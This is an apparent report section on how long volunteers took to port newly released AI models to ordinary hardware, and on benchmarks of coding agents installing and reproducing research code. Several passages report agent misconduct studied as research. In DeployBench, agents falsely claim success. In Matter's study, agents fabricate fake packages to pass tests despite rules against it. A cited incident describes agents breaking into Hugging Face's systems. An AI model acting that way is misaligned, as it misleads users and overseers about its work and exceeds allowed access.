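Choosing the best model after seeing the results slightly favors the laptop, which had five candidates against four. Hilbig probably put the laptop models at a disadvantage by turning off their step-by-step reasoning while letting OpenAI's models use a medium amount. Some of the texts and their correct labels were already public, so any of the models might have seen them in training.

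The models were fast enough for this kind of work. Gemma 4 31B took about 29 minutes to process a typical set of 500 texts, while a model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time took 5 minutes. Giving a model ten texts at once usually saved time, but it sometimes made many of the answers unusable, including 72% of a smaller Gemma model's answers on one task.

The laptop's M2 Pro chip dates from 2023, so its owner could have gained these abilities without buying new hardware. But the tasks suited the laptop well because each answer was only a short label. The results don't show that the same laptop could run a coding agent for hours or find a security flaw.

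A laptop isn't necessarily the cheapest choice. Gemma 4 31B would take roughly 16 hours to produce all 16,425 answers. OpenAI's smallest model in the test produced them for about $4, with an average F1 of 0.632, and the company's flagship would have cost about $71. For most researchers, privacy and a model that stays the same are better reasons than cost to use the laptop.

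## Release histories: how long volunteers took to make models usable

A person who lacks the software for a new model usually waits for someone else to write it. The wait can often be measured, because most of this work happens on public code-sharing sites such as GitHub, which record the date of each change.

Choosing the dates still requires some judgment, because a developer may describe a model months before publishing it, and a version that a programmer can run may be useless to everyone else. Each history below measures the time from when the developer publishes or announces the model to when someone outside publishes a version that other people can run, even if it is slower or less accurate than the original.

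### Code tied to a company's own systems

AlphaFold is DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The first version outperformed the other methods on the hardest proteins at CASP13, a 2018 prediction contest, and DeepMind published its weights and part of its code in January 2020. DeepMind warned in its notes that the code works only on the proteins from the contest (a copy is in Ecosyste.ms' *AlphaFold-baseline*). For any other protein, users first had to compute the network's inputs. DeepMind did not release the code for that step because it was "tightly coupled to our internal infrastructure as well as external tools".

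DeepMind explained how to replace the missing step that produced the model's inputs. It listed 37 inputs and marked 15 as necessary, so a user could fill the other 22 with zeros. For several of the harder inputs, it provided short programs or cited the papers that defined them. Someone who already knew how to search databases for related proteins could have rebuilt the step with some effort. The package also stopped at predicted distances between amino acids, without the later step that turned these distances into a three-dimensional shape.

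Few people had much reason to do that work. DeepMind had presented its approach in December 2018, and other groups had been developing it since. The same month DeepMind published its partial code, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington and its collaborators published trRosetta, a complete program that worked on any protein. They reported that it was more accurate than AlphaFold on the contest proteins. In July 2021, the GitHub user Charmve repackaged DeepMind's old code for beginners, nine days after DeepMind published the far better AlphaFold 2. Four years later, the package had four stars (bookmarks from other users), and nobody had copied it to develop it further, according to Ecosyste.ms.

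Google's system for finding breast cancer in mammograms was harder to replace. Scott McKinney and colleagues described it in *Nature* in January 2020 but didn't publish the training code, which they said had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". They said their written description was detailed enough for others to rebuild the system with public software.

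Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, checked the description and disagreed. For each of the system's three networks, they looked for six basic training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Of the 16 settings that applied, eight were missing and one was unclear. Google had also left out the settings for the random changes it made to images during training, which can considerably affect a model's performance.

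They argued that even if Google couldn't package its internal tools for outsiders, it could have published the code and documentation so that other researchers could at least read the code. They said Google could also have shared the trained weights and a small artificial dataset to show how the program handled images.

The Google researchers added the missing settings in an addendum but still declined to publish the remaining code. They replied that most of the system used components Google had already released, and that much of the rest, which moved data around and coordinated training on Google's own computers, was "of scant scientific value". They said they withheld the weights because regulators treat such software as a medical device, nobody had settled who was liable for its mistakes, companies need income to develop it, and weights can reveal information about the patients in the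 training data.

This reply makes the dependency on private code look like a minor obstacle. If the unpublished code mostly served to run the model on Google's computers, a skilled team could have written its own, but it would still have lacked the weights and some of the training data. Researchers could apply for access to the British mammograms, which made up the larger dataset, but the American ones belonged to a hospital system that had shared them only with Google. Google never released the model, and in 2022 it licensed the technology to iCAD, a mammography software company. Researchers who just needed a breast-screening model could use one whose weights developers at New York University had published in 2019.

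Haibe-Kains and colleagues were right about the code. Being hard to run is a poor reason to withhold code from people who want to read it. A company's claim that its code depends on internal systems is also difficult to check, since only the company can see how much of the code does.

Developers were still using this explanation in 2025. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), which describes a system for finding lung cancer in scans, says that the model's code has "dependencies on internal tooling and infrastructure" and that patent applications therefore prevent its release. This reasoning is odd, because patents are public and protect an invention even when everyone can read how it works. Commercial interest probably explains the decision better. The developers did publish their evaluation code and the model's predictions, so outsiders can check the reported accuracy but can't run the model on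 new scans.

*Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) reports that fewer than 20% of the medical AI papers it examined from PubMed, a database of medical research, linked to a code repository. Papers with authors from industry shared code slightly less often than others. The share with usable code may be even lower, because some of the linked code may be incomplete or broken.

### Protein models without convenient or complete code

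DeepMind published working code and weights for AlphaFold 2 on 15 July 2021, so nobody had to rebuild the model, but it was difficult to run. DeepMind tested its installation on a rented machine with 85 GB of RAM, a data-center GPU and a 3 TB disk. Most of that disk held databases of known proteins, which the program searches for relatives of the protein whose structure the user wants to predict.

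Once the search was complete, the neural network could predict the structure of a protein of 400 amino acids in just over a minute of GPU time, according to Google DeepMind (2021). Within a week of the release, DeepMind offered a slightly simplified version on Google Colab, a service that lets people run programs on Google's computers through a web browser.

A group of academics led by Milot Mirdita, Sergey Ovchinnikov and Martin Steinegger went further with ColabFold, which they described in a paper posted in mid-August 2021. They replaced AlphaFold 2's database search with one that was 40 to 60 times faster and ran it on their own server. A biologist could now paste in a sequence and get a structure without downloading the databases or owning a GPU. The predictions were about as accurate as AlphaFold 2's on the proteins the group tested.

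ColabFold's developers hosted the 3 TB of databases for everyone, so users no longer each needed their own copy. But users then depended on a shared server and had to send it their sequences, which a drug company might not want to do. Very long proteins also needed more memory than Google's free GPUs had.

AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins bind to drugs, DNA and other molecules. DeepMind described it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 without publishing the code or weights. Scientists could use a free website, but DeepMind limited the number of predictions per day, restricted which molecules they could enter and prohibited commercial use. After many researchers complained, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It did so on 11 November and gave the weights to academics who applied for them.

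By then, competitors had trained their own versions from the published description. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in late August, and the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 on 9 September, although both initially restricted commercial use of the weights. Boltz-1 followed on 17 November and was free to use for any purpose. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that three graduate students at MIT built it in four months and matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy.

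The students built Boltz-1 in four months, but by the time it came out, anyone who wanted an unrestricted version of AlphaFold 3 had waited more than six months since the paper. A forecast based only on how long the work takes would miss the weeks before anyone starts. The students must have done nearly all of the work without DeepMind's code, which was released only six days before Boltz-1.

The students could do this because the most expensive input, the training data, was public. AlphaFold 2 and its successors were trained on the Protein Data Bank, a free collection of protein structures measured by scientists over several decades. Righetti and colleagues estimate that the collection cost about $12 billion to produce, while training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. If DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 3 mainly on private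 measurements, the students could have copied the design but probably not the accuracy. Anyone trying to rebuild Google's breast-screening system would have faced roughly the same problem.

### Fitting large models onto smaller machines

Meta announced LLaMA, a group of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but somebody leaked them about a week later. Meta wrote its code for NVIDIA GPUs with enough memory to hold the weights in 16-bit form, so most people who downloaded the leaked files couldn't run them easily.

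On 10 March, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, an inference engine that ran LLaMA on the ordinary processor of an Apple laptop. This was 14 days after Meta's announcement and about a week after the leak. He stored the weights at 4 bits each, which reduced the smallest model from about 14 GB to 4 GB. He wrote the first version in an evening, but it used a library that had taken much longer to develop and already ran the speech recognition model Whisper on laptops.

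Gerganov wasn't certain that the early program worked correctly, the rounding reduced quality somewhat, and the 65-billion-parameter model still needed about 40 GB of memory. But once the code was public, other people quickly adapted it to more machines. llama.cpp now runs on many kinds of processor and GPU and supports quantization from 1.5 to 8 bits. Lee and colleagues credit LLaMA with popularizing the use of language models on home computers, and the forum posts in their study begin on the day Gerganov published the program.

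DeepSeek's R1, published on 20 January 2025, was about ten times the size of the largest LLaMA. The software to run it was almost ready when it came out, because llama.cpp had supported DeepSeek v3, which has the same architecture, since early January. The obstacle was memory, because R1 took up about 700 GB. On 27 January, Unsloth, a small company that makes tools for training models, published a version that took up 131 GB.

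Unsloth reduced most of the model's weights to about 1.58 bits each, enough to distinguish three values, and kept the most sensitive layers at higher precision. When it rounded every layer equally, the model repeated itself endlessly or produced nonsense. The mixed-precision version could hold a conversation and write simple programs, though less reliably than the original.

The 131 GB version of R1 fitted on two 80 GB GPUs. Solaiman and colleagues priced these at about $25,000 each, so the pair cost about $50,000, compared with about $256,000 for the eight larger GPUs needed for the full model. Users could also run the smaller version from ordinary memory at a few words per second. The seven-day port made R1 available to more enthusiasts and small laboratories but did little for the owner of a typical laptop.

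Many people who thought they were running R1 at home were running one of six much smaller models, which had from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made these by training existing models on R1's answers and published them on the same day as R1. Ollama listed them under R1's name. Using users' reports to date R1's arrival on home computers may therefore give a date that is too early.

By 2026, developers and volunteers had learned to avoid much of the delay. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters, came out in mid-February, but llama.cpp (2026) had already added support for the Qwen3.5 series to its main version on 10 February. The published files are 807 GB. The volunteer ubergarm offers smaller versions in *Qwen3.5 397B A17B GGUF*, including one at a nominal 2 bits per weight. Even at exactly 2 bits, the weights would occupy about 99 GB, and 2-bit files are usually larger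 because some layers stay at higher precision.

About two months later, most home users had a better option. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, relays Alibaba's own claim that a new model with 27 billion parameters beat the larger one on all major coding benchmarks. Willison ran the new model from a 16.8 GB file, about a fiftieth of the size of Qwen3.5-397B. For someone who wanted help with programming on one gaming GPU, the new model was probably more useful than any quantized version of the larger one.

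### Eleven weeks for Qwen3-Next

Ports take longer when a model uses operations that existing software doesn't have. Alibaba published Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model, on 11 September 2025. Only some of its layers keep a key-value cache that grows with every token. The others use Gated DeltaNet, which compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size summary, so long texts need less memory and computation.

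The developers of vLLM announced support at the time of the release, and their example command split the model across four GPUs. People who relied on llama.cpp, usually because they had less powerful machines, could not use the model. They asked for support within days, and the request drew more comments that week than any other issue in the project. According to Weekly Project News' *Weekly GitHub Report for Llama.cpp* (2025), some users tried converting the files anyway, but the results stalled or failed. Llama.cpp needed new GPU kernels, the small routines that run a model's calculations on a graphics chip, and commenters expected the work to take specialists months.

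A volunteer with the username pwilkin did most of the work. By 19 October, another user had used the unfinished code to make quantized files, according to CNB's *Qwen3 Next 80B A3B Instruct GGUF*. Anyone who wanted to use them had to download and compile that version of llama.cpp, which took about seven minutes for someone who knew how.

Files existed at this stage, but they weren't much use. SkyMind, in *Qwen/Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking*, raised the matter with a group of volunteers who convert many models, and the group refused to publish any version until llama.cpp had merged the code. Even the smaller models broke down completely after 139 tokens, or about a hundred words, and the larger ones broke down sooner. If the group had published its files, many people would have downloaded them and probably concluded that Qwen3-Next was a bad model.

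The record of the finished change, llama.cpp's *model : Qwen3 Next*, gives some idea of why it took so long. A contributor labelled part of the code "BROKEN", and someone suspected that a matrix had its rows and columns swapped. A later fix dealt with code that failed on Windows in one form and on Macs in another. The record lists Gerganov and Sigbjørn Skjæret, two experienced llama.cpp developers, as co-authors.

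They merged it in late November, and LLM Daily (2025) reported on 29 November that Unsloth had a quantized version. (The newsletter wrongly says that Unsloth had cut the model to 3 billion parameters. Qwen3-Next still has all 80 billion, but uses only about 3 billion for each token.) Ordinary users waited about 11 weeks, while anyone willing to compile unfinished code and put up with its faults waited five to six weeks.

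In December, Qwen3-Next was still much slower than similar models on GPUs that ran llama.cpp through Vulkan, a system that works with many makes of graphics chip. Weekly Project News explains that Vulkan lacked some operations the model needed, so the computer's main processor had to perform them, and work passed back and forth between it and the GPU. In February 2026, the developers rearranged the calculations to avoid unnecessary copying. An article on the website AI Productivity reports that this raised the speed on one machine with two professional GPUs from 87 to 119 tokens per second.

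The effort was useful for more than one model. Alibaba used the same combination of layers from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). This helps explain why llama.cpp supported Qwen3.5 before the model's release. Other developers borrowed parts of the design. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka (2026) finds a similar form of gating in Trinity, another company's model.

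Alibaba repeated the experiment on 26 August 2026 with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of Qwen4's architecture. The model has another new component, which picks out the important parts of a long text. The SGLang engine supported the model that day because SGLang's developers had worked with Alibaba, NVIDIA and AMD. llama.cpp also merged support, according to 0dev's *llama.cpp Merges Support for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next Model*, which describes the model as newly released. This suggests that the wait was shorter than in 2025, but the notice is undated, so it doesn't show how much shorter.

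### Ports that few people used or nobody finished

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published Grok-1 on 17 March 2024. With 314 billion parameters, it was then one of the largest open-weight models. xAI warned that its example code needed a machine with a great deal of GPU memory and that part of the code was deliberately inefficient, because its purpose was to let people check that the model worked. Six days later, llama.cpp merged support that a volunteer called arki05 had written.

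This was a fast port by the measure used for the other models, but Grok-1 never became a common choice for people running their own models. At 4 bits per weight it still needed more than 157 GB of memory, and the version xAI released lacked the further training that makes a model follow instructions or hold a conversation. It scored 73% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model less than a sixth of its size, scored 71%. A month later Meta released Llama 3 70B, which was also much smaller and scored about 80%.

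Unfinished ports are much harder to trace than well-known cases like Grok-1. In llama.cpp's *Feature Request* (2025), opened on 1 December, a user asked for proper support for the speech features of three models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, which had come out that September. When the website Good First Issue listed the request, it had 13 comments and 27 reactions, but nobody had volunteered to do the work. The developers had marked it as needing help and as hard to review. Qwen3-Omni partly worked in llama.cpp, so some users may have had what they needed.

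Such requests are routine. In the last week of November 2025, as llama.cpp was finally gaining support for Qwen3-Next, its users opened six requests for other models or conversions, according to Weekly Project News. The requested models, few of which are likely to appear in histories of open AI, included a modified speech model and programs for reading printed text.

A list of famous ports makes volunteers look faster and more reliable than they are, because people remember projects like llama.cpp that worked and gained millions of users. To correct for this, a researcher could take every model published in a given month, record whether and when each major engine supported it, and keep the unsupported models in the results with the time they had waited so far. Hugging Face and GitHub hold most of the dates. The median wait could be much longer than the delays for LLaMA and R1, or many models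 might have no port at all.

Release histories can overstate how long capable, secretive users took to make a model usable. A company or criminal group may port a model privately, so the first known port may be later than the first real one. The dates in these histories are therefore the latest possible dates for the first port, and they are most useful for judging when ordinary users gained access.

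### Why some took days and others months

Published weights made the largest difference. When the weights were public, volunteers needed at most 11 weeks in the successful cases here. For AlphaFold 3, outsiders had to train a replacement, and they took almost four months to produce one with restrictions. For the breast-screening system, outsiders had neither the weights nor all of the data, and no public copy appeared. The first AlphaFold is an exception, since researchers preferred to build something else even though its weights were public.

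Among models with public weights, how long volunteers took depended most on how closely a model resembled an earlier one. R1 could run on the code for DeepSeek v3, and llama.cpp could run Qwen3.5 on release because volunteers had already spent months on Qwen3-Next. VibeThinker-1.5B, a small reasoning model, was even easier to support because it had the same architecture as Qwen2.5. Weekly Project News reports that when a user asked llama.cpp to support it, the main thing missing was the template for formatting conversations.

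Demand explains less about how long the work took than one might expect. Demand for Qwen3-Next was strong, with 17 comments in a week, but the work still needed someone who knew how to write the missing kernels. Demand probably matters more for whether anyone starts. Once somebody publishes the result, everyone with suitable hardware benefits at once.

The developer can also shorten the delay. Lee and colleagues recommend that developers make new models compatible with the community's software from the first day, so that volunteers can spend their time on new projects instead of repairs. Alibaba did this for SGLang in 2026. A developer that wanted a longer delay could give no notice and use an unfamiliar architecture, but judging by Qwen3-Next, this would add a few months at most if people wanted the model. Most of these ports also date from before coding agents could do much of the work.

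These cases were not a random sample and differed in several factors at once, so they can't show how many days each factor adds. Each delay in the table starts at the developer's publication or announcement.

| Release | Main barrier | Published | First usable outside version | Delay | What was lost or stayed hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AlphaFold | Private code for preparing inputs | January 2020 | trRosetta, a substitute from Baker's laboratory and collaborators, January 2020 | None, but 13 months after DeepMind presented the method | No accuracy lost on the contest proteins; DeepMind's own code remained incomplete |
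| Google's breast-screening system | Private code, weights and data | January 2020 | None | No public version | Outsiders could use only other models |
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 TB of databases and a difficult installation | 15 July 2021 | ColabFold, academic group, by mid-August 2021 | One month or less | Little accuracy lost; long proteins and reliance on a shared server |
| LLaMA | Memory and GPU software | 24 February 2023 | llama.cpp, Gerganov, 10 March 2023 | 14 days | Some quality lost; largest model needed about 40 GB |
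| Grok-1 | Size and inefficient example code | 17 March 2024 | llama.cpp, arki05, 23 March 2024 | 6 days | Too large for most users and not trained for conversation |
| AlphaFold 3 | No code or weights | 8 May 2024 | HelixFold3, Baidu, late August 2024; Boltz-1, MIT students, 17 November 2024 | Almost 4 months; just over 6 months for Boltz-1 | Boltz-1 matched its accuracy; earlier versions restricted commercial use |
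| DeepSeek R1 | Memory | 20 January 2025 | 1.58-bit version, Unsloth, 27 January 2025 | 7 days | Less reliable answers; still 131 GB |
| Qwen3-Next | New architecture | 11 September 2025 | llama.cpp, pwilkin and others, late November 2025 | About 11 weeks; none for vLLM users | Slow on some GPUs for months afterwards |
| Qwen3-Omni's speech features | Missing software | September 2025 | None when Good First Issue listed the request | Unfinished | Other features partly worked |
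| Qwen3.5-397B | Memory | Mid-February 2026 | llama.cpp support, 10 February 2026; low-bit files by ubergarm | None for the software | About 99 GB or more, even at 2 bits |

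## Trials of coding agents: can software remove the remaining work

Porting Qwen3-Next to llama.cpp took about 11 weeks, mainly because few people knew how to write the missing GPU routines. Coding agents can now do much of this work, often running for hours while a person supervises or does something else.

An agent can handle most difficulties that come from not knowing how to do something. It can search for a tool that suits the user's purpose, find compatible library versions, read undocumented code, and rewrite code for a different chip. It is much less help when the obstacle is money or permission. It can quantize a model or pick a smaller one, but it can't add memory to a graphics card, and somebody has to pay for any server it rents. It also can't download weights or data that a developer never published, so it has to build a replacement or give up.

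An agent can reduce the work that remains for each user after a port is published. Suppose, as in one version of the worked example, that a public port takes 6 hours to install, but each of the 9,980 casual users would spend only 5. If an agent cuts each user's work to 2 hours, all of them can use the model. If the agent can also write the port, nobody has to wait for an enthusiast to do it.

### Running other people's research code

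The closest tests of this use code that researchers publish with their papers. This code resembles a newly released model that no popular program supports yet, because a small team wrote it for its own machines and the instructions may be incomplete.

The newest results are by far the best. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the code from 36 papers accepted at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, and asked them to reproduce 1,029 of the published results. Each agent had 24 hours per paper, and eight H100 GPUs for experiments that needed them. An attempt succeeded only if the number fell within a range set by five earlier human-supervised runs and a separate AI auditor found no cheating.

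| Model | Success with the code as published | Success with repaired code and instructions | Cost per paper with the code as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | $97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | $48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | $88 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | $11 |

The costs are for the models' tokens and leave out the GPUs.

Opus 5 made the repaired versions by working through each paper, fixing faults in the code, recording which library versions worked, and writing scripts and a guide. This cost about $140 per paper. One project's code had given all 10,000 test images the same label without producing an error. In another project, Sonnet 4.6 had failed to install image-processing libraries that worked on the H100, but a later session followed the recorded instructions and ran all six experiments.

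Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better with the repaired files than Opus 5 had done with the originals, at about a tenth of the cost. One person with an expensive agent can do the difficult part, and people with cheap agents can then get nearly the same results. A volunteer who publishes a port removes a shared barrier in the same way.

These success rates probably understate how often the agents could get the software working. In the first round of tests, the four agents failed 973 times with the published code, and they succeeded in 813 of those cases when given the repaired files. In 348 of the 813, the agent had run the experiment with the published code but got the wrong number. In another 255, the number was right but the auditor rejected how the agent got it. The agent had not run the experiment at all in the other 210. A person who just wants to use a model has an easier goal than matching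 a published number.

However, the test excluded most of the papers that had little chance of being reproduced. Wang, Meng and colleagues drew 50 papers at random from 241 that had code, then dropped six that lacked code or other materials, four that needed too much computing, and four that relied on closed models. The remaining 36 papers had 1,463 results within the study's scope, and human researchers, who could use coding agents, tried to reproduce them all. Missing materials, dependencies or faulty code stopped them on 12.7% of the results, and a lack of computing power or restricted access stopped them on another 4.4%. So even among papers with public code and manageable hardware needs, people with agents couldn't run about one result in six.

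### When developers publish less

An agent has more to do if a developer has held something back. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) sorted 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference by what their authors had released, then asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each paper.

| What the researchers had published | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
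| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 33 | 15% |

The rates are much lower than in *ReproBridge*, but the two studies aren't comparable. Salunkhe and colleagues used cheaper models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. They also hadn't checked that people could reproduce each result on the same machines. The fall from 41% to 15% is more useful than the rates themselves, because it suggests how much harder an agent's job becomes when it has to write the code from a description.

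Computing power was seldom the problem, since failed attempts used an average of 29% of their available GPU time. The agents' most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing their own version of a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Problems with building software and installing dependencies accounted for only 24 runs.

In some of those 24 runs, the agent had to move code to other hardware. The researchers' machines had ARM processors, for which several packages had no ready-made version. An agent using the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.7 failed on five papers for this reason. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the same problem. On one paper, it solved this by building the package from source code. On another, it substituted a port that it hadn't tested, and the auditor rejected the result.

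### Knowing when the job is done

Earlier in 2026, installation itself was a bigger obstacle. In March, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *ResearchEnvBench* that agents failed mostly because they left out dependencies or combined incompatible versions.

By June, the most common failure in a similar test was stopping too soon. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a bare Linux machine without GPU drivers and asked them to install the software for 51 research projects, with 10 to 60 minutes for each. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 51.0% of the projects, and the weakest model, GPT-5.4-Mini, on 7.8%. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent ended the run itself, and in 60 of those it reported success.

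In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex installed a tool for fine-tuning language models, tried it on a toy model it had written, and declared the job finished. The paper's real experiment then crashed immediately because a library was missing. The agent hadn't seen the researchers' test, which made this kind of mistake more likely. A user with a definite purpose would often notice, since someone who asks for a working chat model and gets an error message knows that the agent isn't finished. Faults that produce no error, like those in the 3-bit Qwen files, are much harder to spot.

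The same agent also repaired a storage program from 2011 that no longer worked with modern libraries. It wrote 52 lines of code to replace a feature that had disappeared, and changed eight other files. GPT-5.4-Mini updated some of the outdated names in the program but couldn't write the replacement code. Old code of this kind is often public but useless to anyone who can't program, so a stronger agent can make it usable for them.

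The way people set up an agent also affects its results. *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents plan an installation, try it and study the errors. It produced a working setup for an average of 43.5 out of 54 projects, compared with 23.5 for ordinary Codex and Claude Code using the same models. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose old, cheap models, so neither figure describes current agents. The ordinary programs also spent much less time on the task, with runs averaging between 23 seconds and a minute and a half, compared with 12 to 43 minutes for the new system. Much of the gain may have come from testing the setup and trying again, which a user could ask any agent to do.

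A public event in summer 2026 gives some idea of how many people can now do this work. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 papers (12%) and confirmed at least one claim in about half. The 12% rate is a poor measure of the agents' ability, because missing materials and small-scale tests limited what participants could check. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a user can't simply trust an agent's report.

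### When a necessary part is private

Private dependencies are a different problem because an agent can't find them by searching. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built four small projects that each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get. One package was on a company's internal network, and another required a password.

Most of the trials used the installation system that *SetupX* (2026) describes. For ordinary installation, Matter cites a success rate of 92% on 100 Python projects, compared with 73% for Claude Code. On the four projects that were impossible to install, the correct response was to say so. Instead, the agent usually wrote a fake package that made the project's tests pass. It did this in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of the 24 runs where the instructions explicitly forbade it.

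Matter had more success with a simpler agent that had both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. With this setup, two models produced no fakes in 16 runs. The tendency to invent a substitute therefore depends partly on how people design and instruct the agent.

A fake package created by an agent may do none of the original's work. A user who can't read code would see a successful installation instead of a failed one, and might then rely on meaningless output.

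Some missing parts are easier to replace. When Matter removed components from three real projects, the agent found them in public sources and restored them correctly. Matter had invented the four private packages, so no description existed that an agent could have used to write a working version. DeepMind's notes on the unpublished part of the first AlphaFold would give an agent much more to work with. For cases like that, the 15% success rate in *RECLAIM* for papers without code is a better guide, though it came from fairly weak agents.

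A developer can also keep withheld material private only if the computers that store it are secure. Matter cites a reported case in which agents given impossible tasks looked for workarounds and broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

### Specialist tools

Many AI models for science are hard to use without training in the subject. RAND, an American research organization, tested how much agents reduce this difficulty in biology. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), seven models chose software for particular jobs and then tried to operate two published tools.

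Six of the seven models scored above 80% when a plain question described a function and gave them a list of 53 tools to choose from. Scores without the list were slightly lower. When the question described a realistic project instead, most scores fell to between about 30% and 70%. Refusals caused part of the drop, but models that answered nearly every question also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so the realistic ones may simply have been harder.

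Models that agreed to operate the tools often succeeded, though most couldn't do so every time. Many attempts followed a sensible plan but failed because of a single data-handling error. Grok 4.3 often gave up when it found that its machine had no GPU, even though its instructions said it didn't need one. Lee, Worland and colleagues think a person watching the agent could have corrected many of these mistakes, even without knowing the tool beforehand. Adding more biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably help.

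The leading closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, refused much of the work, or their developers' filters blocked it. The open-weight models seldom refused and performed about as well on the tasks that both groups attempted. Refusals are therefore a barrier mainly for people who depend on a few companies' models.

The study is good evidence that a person no longer needs to know a field's software well to choose a tool and begin using it. It doesn't test installation, because the researchers had already downloaded the code and installed its libraries, and it doesn't show that the results were scientifically useful. It also has no human comparison, so it can't show how much further a beginner would get with an agent than without one. In *BioDesignBench*, a benchmark from May 2026, the best agents beat a fixed pipeline, a program that always follows the same steps, but they didn't beat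 human experts, so expertise evidently still improves the work even where a person no longer needs it to get started.

In a case study from April 2026, Righetti and colleagues report that a non-biologist with a background in AI engineering used a coding agent to do in a weekend, for about $760, work that had taken an expert several weeks. They note that the engineer could use published code that the expert had lacked, and that they ran no control group. One of the two main results was not statistically significant. An AI engineer has much more technical skill than a typical beginner, so the case is better evidence about the need for biological training than about the need for technical skill.

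### Large ports and longer tasks

Work on ordinary software shows what agents can do when a skilled person directs them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to rewrite Bun, a program for running JavaScript with about 535,000 lines of code, in a different programming language. llama.cpp's volunteers took about seven times as long to add a single model architecture. The comparison is loose, because the volunteers worked in their spare time and had to write new routines for the model, while Sumner had a complete program to copy.

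Two factoring records from September 2026 are closer to the problem of moving a model to new hardware, because in both cases agents adapted existing open-source programs to run on GPUs. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors, and the public record for a standard set of test numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude.

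The programs had long been public, but few people had the skill and patience to adapt them. Agents removed much of that difficulty, while the computing power came from idle machines at hand. Someone without access to many GPUs couldn't have repeated the result by copying the finished code. Factoring also suits agents because anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two factors.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures agents' abilities more generally by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In a November 2026 report on models' skill at AI research, METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025. Public models had since reached up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers, and the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

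The 100-hour port in the worked example is still beyond that. If the trend continued, agents would complete such a task half the time after about seven more months. A 50% success rate is useful for a port because only one attempt has to work. Three independent attempts would have an 87.5% chance of at least one success. In practice, however, an agent may fail on the same obstacle each time, and somebody has to recognize which attempt worked.

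METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear goal. Porting a model fits that description fairly well when the developer's own code is available, since the port should give nearly the same output as the original. It fits less well when the original can't run outside the company, because the agent then has nothing to compare its work with.

### How much skill still matters

The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that a lack of technical skill no longer keeps people out. If a developer has published everything and the user has suitable hardware, a leading agent can usually install the software and repair ordinary faults. The theory treated complicated installation as something each user must overcome alone, but it is now a much smaller obstacle for anyone willing to pay for such an agent. Missing ports should also appear sooner, because many more people can attempt them.

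These trials do not show that a complete beginner can now use any published model. Skilled people chose the tasks, prepared the machines and judged the results. None of the trials gave beginners an agent and a newly released model and measured how many got it working. The biology novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often scored lower with AI models than the models scored alone, which suggests that beginners may also get less from a coding agent than its benchmark results imply.

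Researchers could test this by recruiting people who have never programmed, giving them identical computers, and randomly assigning an agent to some of them. They would need to check whether the installed model works, since both agents and beginners may wrongly report that it does. They should also count the people who never start, since many of Chen and Yang's students ignored a free tool.

Hardware limits even the best agent's usefulness. The GPU experiments in *ReproBridge* ran on eight H100s, which few individuals could afford. An agent may be able to fit a model into less memory, but llama.cpp's volunteers already do this well.

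People who want to avoid hosted services need hardware for the agent as well as for the model they want to use, because a strong agent is itself a large model. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the four models in *RECLAIM*, fits on a gaming GPU in quantized form, but it accounted for 19 of the 31 runs that failed before producing any number.

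## Observed misuse: what changed when a harmful use became easy

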